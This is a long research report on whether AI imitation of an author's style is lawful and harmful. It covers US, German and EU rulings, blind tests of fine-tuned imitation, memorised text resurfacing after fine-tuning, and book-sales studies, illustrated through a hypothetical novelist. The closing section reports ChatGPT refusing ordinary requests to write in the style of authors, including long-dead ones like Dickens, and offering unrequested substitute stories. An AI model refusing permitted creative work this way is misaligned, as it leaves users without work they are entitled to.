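No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for imitating an author's style, and book authors have rarely asked a court to do so. They mention style in support of other claims: that a chatbot's answer copies a particular book, that AI-written books take readers away from human-written ones, or that a developer must have trained its model on their work. The claim about lost readers matters most to a novelist like Ruth Pallister, because output B, the story about the night mechanic, could count against the developer even though the story copies nothing. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in June 2025 and disagreed about that claim.

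### Outputs that resemble a book

US copyright owners control derivative works, such as translations, sequels and film versions. Some of the first authors to sue AI developers argued that everything a model writes derives from the books it was trained on, so they did not need to compare texts. On that theory, output A would infringe the copyright in *The Ferry Register*, as would anything else the model wrote, even a shopping list. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the theory in November 2023, in a suit against Meta, and told the authors they would have to prove that the outputs contained some part of their books. In February 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI because the authors had not pointed to any output that resembled their books.

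The authors suing OpenAI in New York pointed to specific ChatGPT outputs. Their case is one of roughly a dozen that the courts merged for pretrial proceedings, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let their claim over the outputs go ahead. He relied on a detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a possible sequel, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

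Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, which courts use for works that mix protected and unprotected elements. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), the judge compares only the protected elements, here Martin's setting, plot and characters, and ignores stock themes and abstract ideas. Stein concluded that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar to Martin's books. He thought the summary was an attempt to condense the central protected elements, even though it left out many plot twists. He said he would have reached the same result by asking what an ordinary observer would see.

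Stein also wrote that the summary "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work", and that ChatGPT had done this by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". "Tone and feel" therefore seems to refer to those elements rather than to Martin's prose style, which a summary in a chatbot's usual prose presumably doesn't resemble. The outputs in the case are closest to output C, which retells Pallister's scenes in new sentences. The ruling would help her sue over C but would hardly help with B.

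Style had helped the defendants in one of Stein's earlier rulings, which concerned summaries of news articles. He found that the summaries took only unprotected elements, such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Nobody owns facts, so much of what copyright protects in a news article is how the reporter presents them, and a summary that presents them differently may take nothing protected. In a novel, copyright also protects the detailed plot, so retelling that plot in a different style would not be enough to make output C lawful.

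Stein decided only that the authors' claim could continue, and he left fair use for later. In September 2026 OpenAI asked him to rule for it without a trial. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the summaries are no different from those on Wikipedia and Goodreads, and nobody who wanted to read a long novel would settle for a summary. OpenAI also wrote that the authors' expert had prompted ChatGPT more than 5.3 million times and obtained only three passages longer than 300 words, all from one of Martin's books. According to the company, no more than seven in ten million ChatGPT conversations repeated text from the plaintiffs' books.

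These figures come from one side, but they suggest that ordinary users rarely get anything like output D, which repeats whole passages. They are little help in judging how often users get something like C, because a search for repeated wording won't find a plot that a chatbot has retold in different words.

On November 11, 2025, the Munich regional court ruled largely against OpenAI in a case about word-for-word copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had sued over nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced when users asked for them. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance, so the models must have memorised them. It considered both the memorised lyrics inside the models and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers to be copies. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they asked for, but the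 court held the company responsible because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics. The court also found that the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover keeping whole lyrics in a model. OpenAI could still appeal.

Nobody in the Munich case claimed to own a style, and the court's reasoning would be hard to apply to such a claim. A judge can compare a chatbot's answer with a lyric line by line, but that method doesn't suit Pallister's style, which is spread over nine novels. One of GEMA's claims came closer to imitation. GEMA argued that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them, but the court rejected this.

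### A news summary and some dolphins

The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering the harder question of how closely a chatbot may follow a text without repeating it. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the court's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a July 2023 article on a free Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton. The article reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to introduce freshwater dolphins into an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise it. Gemini's summary described a special pool, gave its dimensions and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins, none of which was in the article.

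The site's owner, Like Company, sued under a separate EU right for press publishers, which covers how internet services use their publications online. It does not claim copyright in the articles. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges on how to decide the case (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion does not bind them, and they have only begun to deliberate.

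In Szpunar's view, the publishers' right protects an article's specific form of expression but not its facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot's answer can infringe if it reuses that form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot can also infringe by bypassing a paywall or other effective barrier to reach the article. Szpunar thought the chatbot's provider should be responsible if such copying is inherent to its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

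Rijo notes that a paraphrase can still infringe under this test, but that Szpunar did not think the dolphin summary did. The test leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An answer that keeps an article's structure and best phrases might infringe, while one that reports the same events in a different order and tone probably would not. Style could matter here as it did in Stein's ruling on news, because a chatbot that drops the reporter's style is more likely to have taken only facts.

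Output B would be safe under Szpunar's test. A reader could recognise Pallister's manner in it, but not the form of any particular book. B also does not replace any of her books, because its readers would still need *The Ferry Register* to find out what happens to Agnes Toll. For novels, however, the ordinary EU test of recognisable creative elements applies. Pallister would not have to prove that a text replaces her book, so output C is at least as risky for a developer as a close paraphrase of a news article.

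### Competition from books that copy nothing

An author who cannot win a copyright claim over any of a model's output may still win one over its training. Developers copy whole books to train a model, and in the United States they defend this copying as fair use. One of the four fair use factors is the effect of the use on the market for the original. Judges disagree about whether that effect includes competition from AI-written works that don't themselves infringe copyright.

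In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of Claude in August 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025). On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training the models was fair use, and that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought and replace the paper copies with digital ones. But Anthropic's use of pirated copies to build a central library was infringing, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*.

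The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books or their style for users, which helped Anthropic. Alsup observed that its models had not given the public even "one author's identifiable expressive style", assuming only for the sake of argument that copyright could protect such a style. He also thought that a person who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their best prose would obviously not infringe. Output B differs from such a blend because the user asks for one particular writer's style, and Alsup did not have to decide whether that difference matters.

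He rejected the argument about competition. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, Congress did not pass the Copyright Act to protect authors from competitors.

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. That came to about $3,000 per book. The amount reflects the number of books Anthropic had downloaded, not how well Claude could imitate their authors. The authors kept any claims over Claude's outputs. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed what Alsup had said about training or style.

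Chhabria ruled on the same question two days after Alsup, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case in which he had earlier rejected the derivative work theory. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because children who learn to write well will produce a limited number of books, while a language model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, by the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, praises this reply and calls Alsup's analogy absurd.

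Chhabria based his own reasoning on market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI works can harm the market for a book even if none of them copies it. He reasoned that an AI-written romance replaces a human author's book when a reader buys it instead. He thought AI books would probably not take many sales from well-known authors such as Agatha Christie, whose readers look for them by name, but could keep new authors from being noticed.

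The thirteen authors in the case lost anyway. Their main arguments were that Meta's model, Llama, could repeat parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Tests designed to make Llama repeat the books had produced no more than about fifty words from any of them. Chhabria also rejected the argument about fees as circular, because anyone who relies on fair use has avoided paying for a licence. The authors had barely argued market dilution and had no evidence that AI books had reduced their sales. Chhabria said that they had made the wrong arguments, and that others with better evidence would often win.

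Chhabria agreed with earlier judges that copyright does not protect style. His theory does not depend on imitation, so even Output A, the generic ghost story, could draw readers away from Pallister's novels. But imitation weakens his reason for thinking well-known authors are fairly safe. A reader who wants a Ruth Pallister novel won't be satisfied with just any ghost story, but might be satisfied with Output B. If chatbots can supply convincing imitations on request, authors with the most recognisable styles could lose the protection he thought their names gave them.

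The U.S. Copyright Office had made a similar point in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, which courts do not have to follow. It accepted that copyright does not protect style as such, but concluded that a model can harm an author's market by producing work stylistically similar to hers. It gave the example of thousands of AI-written romance novels that reduce sales of the human-written ones the model learned from. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", but relied on the wording of the statute, which refers to a use's effect on the market without limiting the kinds of effect that count.

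OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) have asked Stein to reject the theory in the New York case. OpenAI argues that harm counts only if it comes from a substitute that contains the author's protected expression. It quotes a treatise by the copyright lawyer William Patry, who accepts that copying "a work's overall style" may reduce sales but thinks courts should ignore the loss. It also relies on the litigation over Google Books, which shows short extracts from scanned books in response to searches. The Second Circuit gave no weight to sales lost when readers who only wanted a fact found it in an extract and didn't buy the book. OpenAI argues that harm the law ignores does not start to count just because there is more of it.

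The plaintiffs reply that AI-generated books are already flooding the market. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Chhabria's warning that AI companies are creating something that will often "dramatically undermine the market for those works". In response, OpenAI cites a study by its economist, who found no significant difference in sales between more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books and a set of books OpenAI had not trained on.

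The two sides are partly talking about different acts. Output B copies nothing, so it needs no fair use defence, but a developer does need one for copying Pallister's novels in training, and the statute requires courts to consider how that copying affects her market. A human imitator is in a different position mainly because someone who reads her novels and learns to write like her has made no copies and needs no defence.

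That is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it needs a limit. A model that had never processed Pallister's novels could still write ghost stories that compete with them, and she should not be able to attribute those lost sales to the copying of her books. Output A is therefore weak evidence of harm from training on her work. Output B is better evidence, because the model must have learned her particular habits from somewhere. If courts accept market dilution with that limit, developers will have a legal reason to discourage close imitation even though nobody owns the style.

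The United States (2026) raised a different concern in a September 1 filing in the New York litigation. It warned that an "erroneous fair use ruling" would hamper competition between developers, because only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. Training licence fees would apply to every book a developer used, including books by authors whom no user asks the model to imitate.

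Competition could become an issue under EU law because the training copies behind output B need the text and data mining exception, which is subject to the three-step test. Pallister could argue that training on her novels conflicts with their normal exploitation, because the model then produces work that competes with them.

Szpunar would probably reject that argument. He concluded that the exception generally covers training, and that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the opinion's assumptions about the market, including that copyright does not protect against competition as such and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. So Szpunar accepted that rightsholders would lose some money and still thought the exception applied. An author who objects only that AI stories compete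 with hers would have little chance under this approach, though she could still opt out of the exception.

There are reasons to be cautious about Szpunar's conclusion. He thinks the Court should not answer the questions about training, because they are hypothetical in this case, and he calls some of his views on such matters provisional. Schrepel adds that 18 of the opinion's 34 market assumptions cite no source. Schrepel accepts that several of them are standard, but Szpunar also suggests that chatbot answers may help the press more than they replace it. Novelists and publishers could reasonably ask for evidence before a court relied on a similar assumption about fiction.

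### Imitation as evidence of training

Authors often don't know which books a developer used to train a model, so some have pointed to the model's output. When the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in 2023, they cited ChatGPT's summaries of their novels as a sign that it had trained on them. A good imitation of an author's style could also suggest that a model trained on that author's work, which is why the French senators behind the bill on AI training want courts to accept it as a clue.

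As their cases have gone on, American authors have had less need to show that a model sounds like them to prove copying, because US courts can make a developer hand over its records. According to the Authors Guild, OpenAI and Microsoft do not dispute that they copied the plaintiffs' books. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on collections of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

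Like Company had much less evidence. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, which is one reason he considered the training questions hypothetical. An accurate summary of the articles would not have proved that Gemini was trained on them, because Gemini can fetch web pages while preparing an answer. Evidence about style has the same problem. A chatbot that searches for Ruth Pallister might find a sample chapter and copy its sentence rhythm in output B, even if her novels were never in its training data.

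The authors in New York also use style to show why OpenAI wanted their books. The Authors Guild argues that training encoded the books' "word choice, syntax, turns of phrase, characters" in the model, and that all of these are protected. OpenAI says the model learned broad statistical patterns that copyright doesn't cover. Each side is partly right, since copyright can protect a well-developed character but not a preference for short sentences.

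The argument could still help the authors a little under another fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, because courts give creative books more protection than factual ones. Chhabria found that this factor favoured the authors in *Kadrey*, but it did not change the result because he gave far more weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

### Questions still before the courts

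Stein could be the next judge to rule on market dilution. On September 4, 2026, the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked him to decide without a trial that OpenAI's and Microsoft's copying was not fair use. The defendants also filed motions, and he does not appear to have ruled yet. OpenAI identifies *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as the only decisions so far on training language models with copyrighted books. Both came from trial judges in California, whose rulings do not bind Stein. Law360's *IP Notebook* describes the theory behind the plaintiffs' argument as unsettled.

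Stein also has to address a claim that the outputs themselves infringe, which was missing from both California rulings. OpenAI had hoped to get rid of this claim early, according to *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* from ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The examples that persuaded Stein to keep it used Martin's plot and characters, so he can decide whether they infringe without ruling on outputs that imitate only an author's style.

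No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's story like B infringes a novelist's copyright, though older American decisions strongly suggest that it does not. A clear ruling on B may take years, because an author who can also point to a copied plot or passage will rely on that instead. The artists suing Midjourney have come closest to getting a ruling on style by claiming that their visual styles are trade dress, but the judge has put off that question, and it concerns pictures rather than prose.

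No court has decided whether training is still fair use when the model imitates a particular living author on request. The plaintiffs before Alsup did not allege such imitation, and those before Chhabria offered no evidence of lost sales. Pallister would have a stronger case than either group if she could show that a chatbot wrote convincing imitations of her work, that readers chose them over her novels, and that the chatbot could not have written them as well without copying her books.

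Fine-tuning a model on one author's work would be harder to defend than general training. Alsup and Chhabria ruled on models trained on enormous collections of text, and Alsup stressed that Claude's style came from thousands of works. A company that fine-tuned a model on Pallister's nine novels alone would be copying them to produce fiction that reads like hers, which is close to her own purpose in writing them. She could also more easily link any loss of readers to the copying. Even if the model's stories contained no more copied expression than output B, the company might have to pay for the copies it made in training.

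## How well can AI imitate a living author, and does it cost authors readers or income?

A model imitates an author much better when it is fine-tuned on that author's books, though this is also harder to defend in court than general training. In the most thorough test so far, readers usually preferred a page by a fine-tuned model to one by a skilled human imitator. Expert readers thought poorly of imitations by models that were only given a prompt. It is less clear whether imitation costs authors money, because studies of the book market measure the effects of AI books in general, not just imitations.

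### A blind test with 50 authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well AI can imitate authors, and recorded their questions and methods in advance. They chose 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs).

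For each author, three of these writers each wrote an imitation of up to 450 words. They were paid $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage.

Readers then compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. Some chose the better written excerpt. Others also saw a real passage by the author and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The 28 MFA writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated people, recruited online, served as general readers.

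In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors from the list, using the author's complete works except the passages on which the human excerpts were based. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with the three human ones. The two halves produced 10,920 judgments.

| Readers and type of model | Closer to the author's style: odds ratio (AI chosen) | Better written: odds ratio (AI chosen) |
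|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, prompted models | 0.16 (about 29%) | 0.13 (about 27%) |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.06 (about 51%) | 1.82 (about 57%) |
| Expert readers, fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI excerpts, and one below 1 favours the human ones. These ratios can make the preferences sound stronger than they were, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that experts picked the AI excerpt about three times out of four, not eight times out of nine. The study reports the percentages for fine-tuned models, and those for prompted models can be calculated from their odds ratios in the same way.

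When the AI was only prompted, experts clearly preferred the human imitations, while general readers saw little difference in style and slightly preferred the AI's writing. Fine-tuning changed the experts' judgments of style far more than their judgments of quality, and the AI's lead on quality was modest. The general readers' preferences call for some caution because these readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement in the prompting test was about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts' was 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality.

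The fine-tuned models won more than half of their style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. Authors who had published more were not noticeably easier to imitate, so Ruth Pallister's nine novels would probably be enough for a model to imitate her style.

Fine-tuning also made the text hard to identify as AI-written. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For GPTZero, another detector, the figures were 91% and 0%. Part of the reason is that fine-tuning removed clichés, which had made the prompted excerpts easier to detect and less appealing to the expert readers.

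Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. To produce a finished novel from the model's text, someone would still have to plan the book, join the pieces and edit them, and the $81 doesn't include that work.

### What the blind test leaves open

Readers in this study compared AI passages with imitations by human writers, not with passages by the original authors, such as Rushdie. The results therefore do not show that readers prefer AI to the authors it copies. A reader could think a fine-tuned model imitates Pallister better than an MFA student does and still want to read Pallister's next novel.

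The comparison was also uneven, because the fine-tuned models were trained on each author's complete works, while the human writers received 20 passages in their instructions. Readers made 4,320 judgments in the fine-tuning test, but they judged only 30 AI excerpts, one for each author.

Every excerpt followed a detailed description of a real passage by the author. This isolates style well because everyone writes about the same thing, but it makes the results less comparable to output B, the story about the night mechanic. A model imitating Pallister from a description of a scene she has already planned does not have to invent a scrapped bus or decide why it matters.

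Length is probably the most serious limit. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a page is enough to show voice and quality, but they accept that the models they tested could not keep a long narrative coherent on their own. Readers who enjoy a mannerism for 450 words may also tire of it over 300 pages. No published experiment appears to have had readers compare whole AI-written novels in a living author's style with human imitations.

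The readers also spent no money when making their choices, and did not know that a machine had written half of the excerpts. The researchers acknowledge that knowing this might change the readers' preferences.

All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may need less help to imitate an author. The fine-tuning results are also a poor guide to what most users can get, since few people would buy an author's complete works, convert them to plain text and pay to train a model. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which describes the same pair of experiments, reports that fine-tuning took on average 583 times as much text as prompting. Even the prompting test was more elaborate than a typical request, because five PhD students in English literature helped choose the samples and describe each style.

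Chakrabarty and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from outside the laboratory, a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. That lead is small, and the quiz measured which passages readers liked, not whether the passages sounded like a particular author.

### Studies that found weaker imitation

Other researchers have concluded that AI imitates authors poorly. Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll at Washington University in St. Louis asked GPT for new works in the style of ten nineteenth-century authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They trained a program to tell real texts from imitations using 207 features, such as sentence length and word frequency. The program was right 99% of the time, according to WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors*.

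That result is compatible with the blind test, in which Pangram caught 97% of the prompted excerpts but general readers still thought them as close to the author's style as the human versions. Software can detect a slight overuse of one kind of word, while a reader who recognises the short sentences and the damp ghosts may be satisfied. The readers' judgment matters more in a dispute about whether AI imitations take an author's readers.

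Twain was the exception. The program classified GPT's imitations of him as genuine far more often than GPT's imitations of anyone else. Kirilloff and Carroll suspect this is because most of the online text associated with Twain is by Twain, whereas Austen and Dickens have inspired large amounts of fan fiction and retellings, but they have not yet tested this. If they are right, a living novelist with few imitators could be easier to copy than a famous one, provided her books were in the training data.

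The tests on ordinary writers are harder to dismiss because they used newer models. Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, could imitate individual reviewers. They counted an imitation as successful if software rated it similar enough to a sample of the reviewer's writing to be by the same person. Most of the models did poorly. Their texts tended to be closer to each model's usual style than to the reviewer's, and Gemini did best largely by copying.

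The models had much less to work with than in the 50-author study, because each request included only one sample and they could not have learned much about an unknown Amazon customer in training. Reviewers who wrote consistently were easier to imitate, but an unusual style did not reliably make a reviewer easier or harder to imitate. Pallister writes the same way in her ghost stories and her comic novel, which on this evidence would help an imitator.

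Gupta and Ishihara also summarise earlier studies, whose results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that models imitated people better in emails and news articles than in blogs and forums, where individual writing varies more. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations did not get past software that checks authorship. But another team, using more deliberate attacks on such software, passed a text off as someone else's in up to 78% of attempts.

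*Decoding AI Authorship* was published in 2026, but it tested the same three models as Chakrabarty and colleagues, which were already old by then. It gave them only an author's name and a topic. Such a short prompt is a reasonable way to study what a model does without help, but a poor result would not show how well a determined imitator could do. Nor does a good result from fine-tuning show what a casual request would produce. Someone who types Pallister's name into a chatbot is somewhere between these studies, because the model is newer than most of those tested but has not been fine-tuned on her books.

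### Can a model learn the style without reciting the books?

A model that has learned to write like Pallister might also repeat her sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked excerpts from their fine-tuned models for copying and found little overlap with the imitated authors' text. The excerpts therefore look more like output B than output D, which copies whole passages.

Later work by some of the same researchers is less reassuring. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on an author's other books, the models reproduced up to 60% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data.

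That 60% includes every match of five or more words, added up over many attempts. In the tests on a single author's work, about 90% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and fewer than 2% were in runs of 50 or more. A match of six words is very little copying, though control tests showed that chance could not explain most of the total. Copying is much clearer in the worst cases, such as when GPT-4o reproduced more than two-thirds of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

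Models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also recited text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect when the researchers tested for text from *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little effect. The recited text must therefore have come from the models' original training, and fine-tuning made it accessible again.

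This partly supports treating style and text separately, because the models could imitate an author without reciting the author's book, and the recitation had a different source from the style training. But in practice the same procedure can cause both. A company that sold a Pallister model would have to check its output for sentences copied from her or any other author. Its customers could not avoid the problem just by asking for a different scene, because about 40% of GPT-4o's longer recitations came from a part of the book other than the one requested.

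Still, Liu and colleagues always asked for scenes from real books. A model asked for a story about a bus depot would probably reproduce text from *The Ferry Register* less often, but they did not measure this. They also found that models reproduced much more text from popular books than from obscure ones, so the risk is greatest for bestselling authors.

### What has happened to book sales

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new ebooks released on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. They ran AI detection on more than 50,000 titles and found AI text in over half of those released in 2025. Most of the AI books had very few readers. Authors who used AI tended to be less experienced, and their earlier books had been less popular, which explains most of the difference between AI books and others.

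Reimers and Waldfogel find little sign that established authors have stopped writing. In the latest version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they report that authors who were active before chatbots spread have released more books since then, while their output of books without AI text has stayed stable. These counts don't measure income, because an author can publish as often as before and earn less from each book.

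Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, using daily sales records from a large publisher, in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They counted a book as substantially AI-written if the AI detector Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its text. These books made up 20% of the sample and earned 11.3% of the revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

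The number of books selling in a quarter grew about 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew about 9-fold. The number of titles would probably have outgrown revenue even without AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, and books stay on sale after their best months have passed.

A fairer comparison uses each book's sales up to 90 days after release. By that measure, revenue per book rose in 2024, but in six of eight genre groups it was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight. Because that second result excludes AI books, low-earning ones cannot have caused it simply by lowering the average.

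The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. AI books reached this group later and to a lesser extent than any other, which fits the idea that they caused the losses elsewhere. Most of Pallister's novels would belong to this group. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the association they found does not prove AI books caused the losses. Genres differ in many ways, and readers may have wanted more horror.

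Both market studies used Pangram, the program that missed 97% of the fine-tuned excerpts in the blind test. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that AI detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a newer version of Pangram, which is better at catching disguised AI writing, but they do not report testing it on text from models fine-tuned on a specific author. If it still misses most of that text, the most convincing imitations are in the group labelled as having no AI text, and the studies could be missing the books that matter most to a novelist who complains about imitation.

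### What authors report

Surveys measure the effect on income more directly, though they rely on what authors believe has happened to them. In a survey of UK novelists, 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income and 85% expected it to in future, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. One reason was the loss of other work that supports novel writing. For example, a novelist who also writes advertising copy can lose that income even if no AI imitates her fiction.

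The Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, found a similar pattern when it surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work because of AI, while 65% of fiction writers thought it would reduce their future income.

Authors' incomes were already falling before chatbots became popular. CREATe, a copyright research centre, has surveyed British authors since 2006, and its latest survey, in 2022, found a consistent decline in their incomes. Lower incomes in 2025 are therefore not enough to show that AI was responsible.

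Some authors have found imitations of their books on sale. InsideHook's *AI-Generated Books on Amazon Are Hurting Authors and the Publishing Industry* repeats NPR's reporting on lookalikes of books by the journalist Kara Swisher and the writer Marie Arana. The head of the Authors Guild told NPR that AI tools let sellers produce low-quality versions quickly. Respondents to the Cambridge survey also described AI imitations of their books, including some sold under the respondents' names, iAfrica reported.

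These lookalikes can take sales from an author without imitating her style. A shopper who buys a fake because it has Pallister's name on the cover is deceived before reading any of it, so output A, the generic ghost story, would work as well as output B.

### How much of the harm comes from imitating one author?

Most of the measured harm could happen even if no model imitated any author. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a producer of romance novels who reportedly released more than 200 books under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book. Such books compete a little with every romance novelist's work, and blocking requests for a named author's style would not remove them from sale.

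Some commercially published writers use AI to imitate particular authors. One fantasy novelist published a book that still contained a prompt asking an AI to copy another writer's style. More careful writers would delete such prompts, so nobody knows how many other books were written with similar ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found another possible sign of borrowing. They looked for rare phrases, defined as those of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text of the 50 top-earning AI books, compared with 37.7% for the top-earning books without AI text. Among the AI bestsellers, books with more of these phrases also earned more. But the measure counts overlap with all earlier books together, so it cannot show that an AI book took its phrases from Pallister, or that readers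 bought it because it sounded like her.

The illustration market is a partial comparison. On Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, illustrators who did not rely on AI posted less after a popular image generator appeared, and their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks. According to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, comic artists suffered less, because a comic needs the same style from one image to the next. A novel needs consistency for even longer, which may have given novelists similar protection from early models. Any such protection will shrink if models get better at long works.

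The sales comparison by OpenAI's economist doesn't settle whether AI imitation reduces authors' sales, because large numbers of AI romance novels could hurt the books OpenAI trained on and other books equally. To isolate the effect of imitation, a researcher would need to compare sales for authors whom users often ask a chatbot to imitate with sales for similar authors whom they rarely name. The chatbot companies have the records of those requests.

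ChatGPT's policy change in July 2026 offers another way to test whether its imitations had been taking readers from living authors. If they had, sales of the most imitated authors' books might recover a little compared with those of other authors. The sales records that Chakrabarty and colleagues used end in June 2026, before the change. Even with later figures, a lack of recovery would be hard to interpret, because people who wanted a new Pallister story could have used another chatbot.

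## Which style requests do chatbots refuse, and how do style filters work?

By mid-July 2026, ChatGPT was refusing to imitate living authors, and by the end of the month it was also refusing to imitate some dead ones. OpenAI does not appear to have announced these restrictions or explained how they work. Most of the other chatbots tested that month still wrote the imitations.

### The July 2026 refusals

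On July 15, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of 35 responses from five chatbots. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), ChatGPT declined to imitate living authors in the audit but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway were among those it imitated, according to Keverenge's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026). By July 27, ChatGPT was refusing requests from the technology site Ars Technica to imitate Dickens and Hemingway, as well as J.K. Rowling.

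Other journalists then tried their own requests. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* describes a refusal to imitate Agatha Christie. *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza* (2026), from the Polish site Spider's Web, reports refusals for the fantasy novelist Andrzej Sapkowski and the poet Czesław Miłosz, who died in 2004. The restriction therefore also applied to authors who wrote in Polish.

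These refusals were fairly soft. ChatGPT told Engadget that it couldn't closely imitate Christie, then offered a story with the qualities she is known for, so the refusal looked more like a disclaimer. When Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style, ChatGPT declined to copy King's phrasing but wrote a version with chatty narration and creeping dread. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) recounts Fast Company tests in which a request for John Steinbeck's style produced a similar refusal and an unrequested 750-word story set in the Depression.

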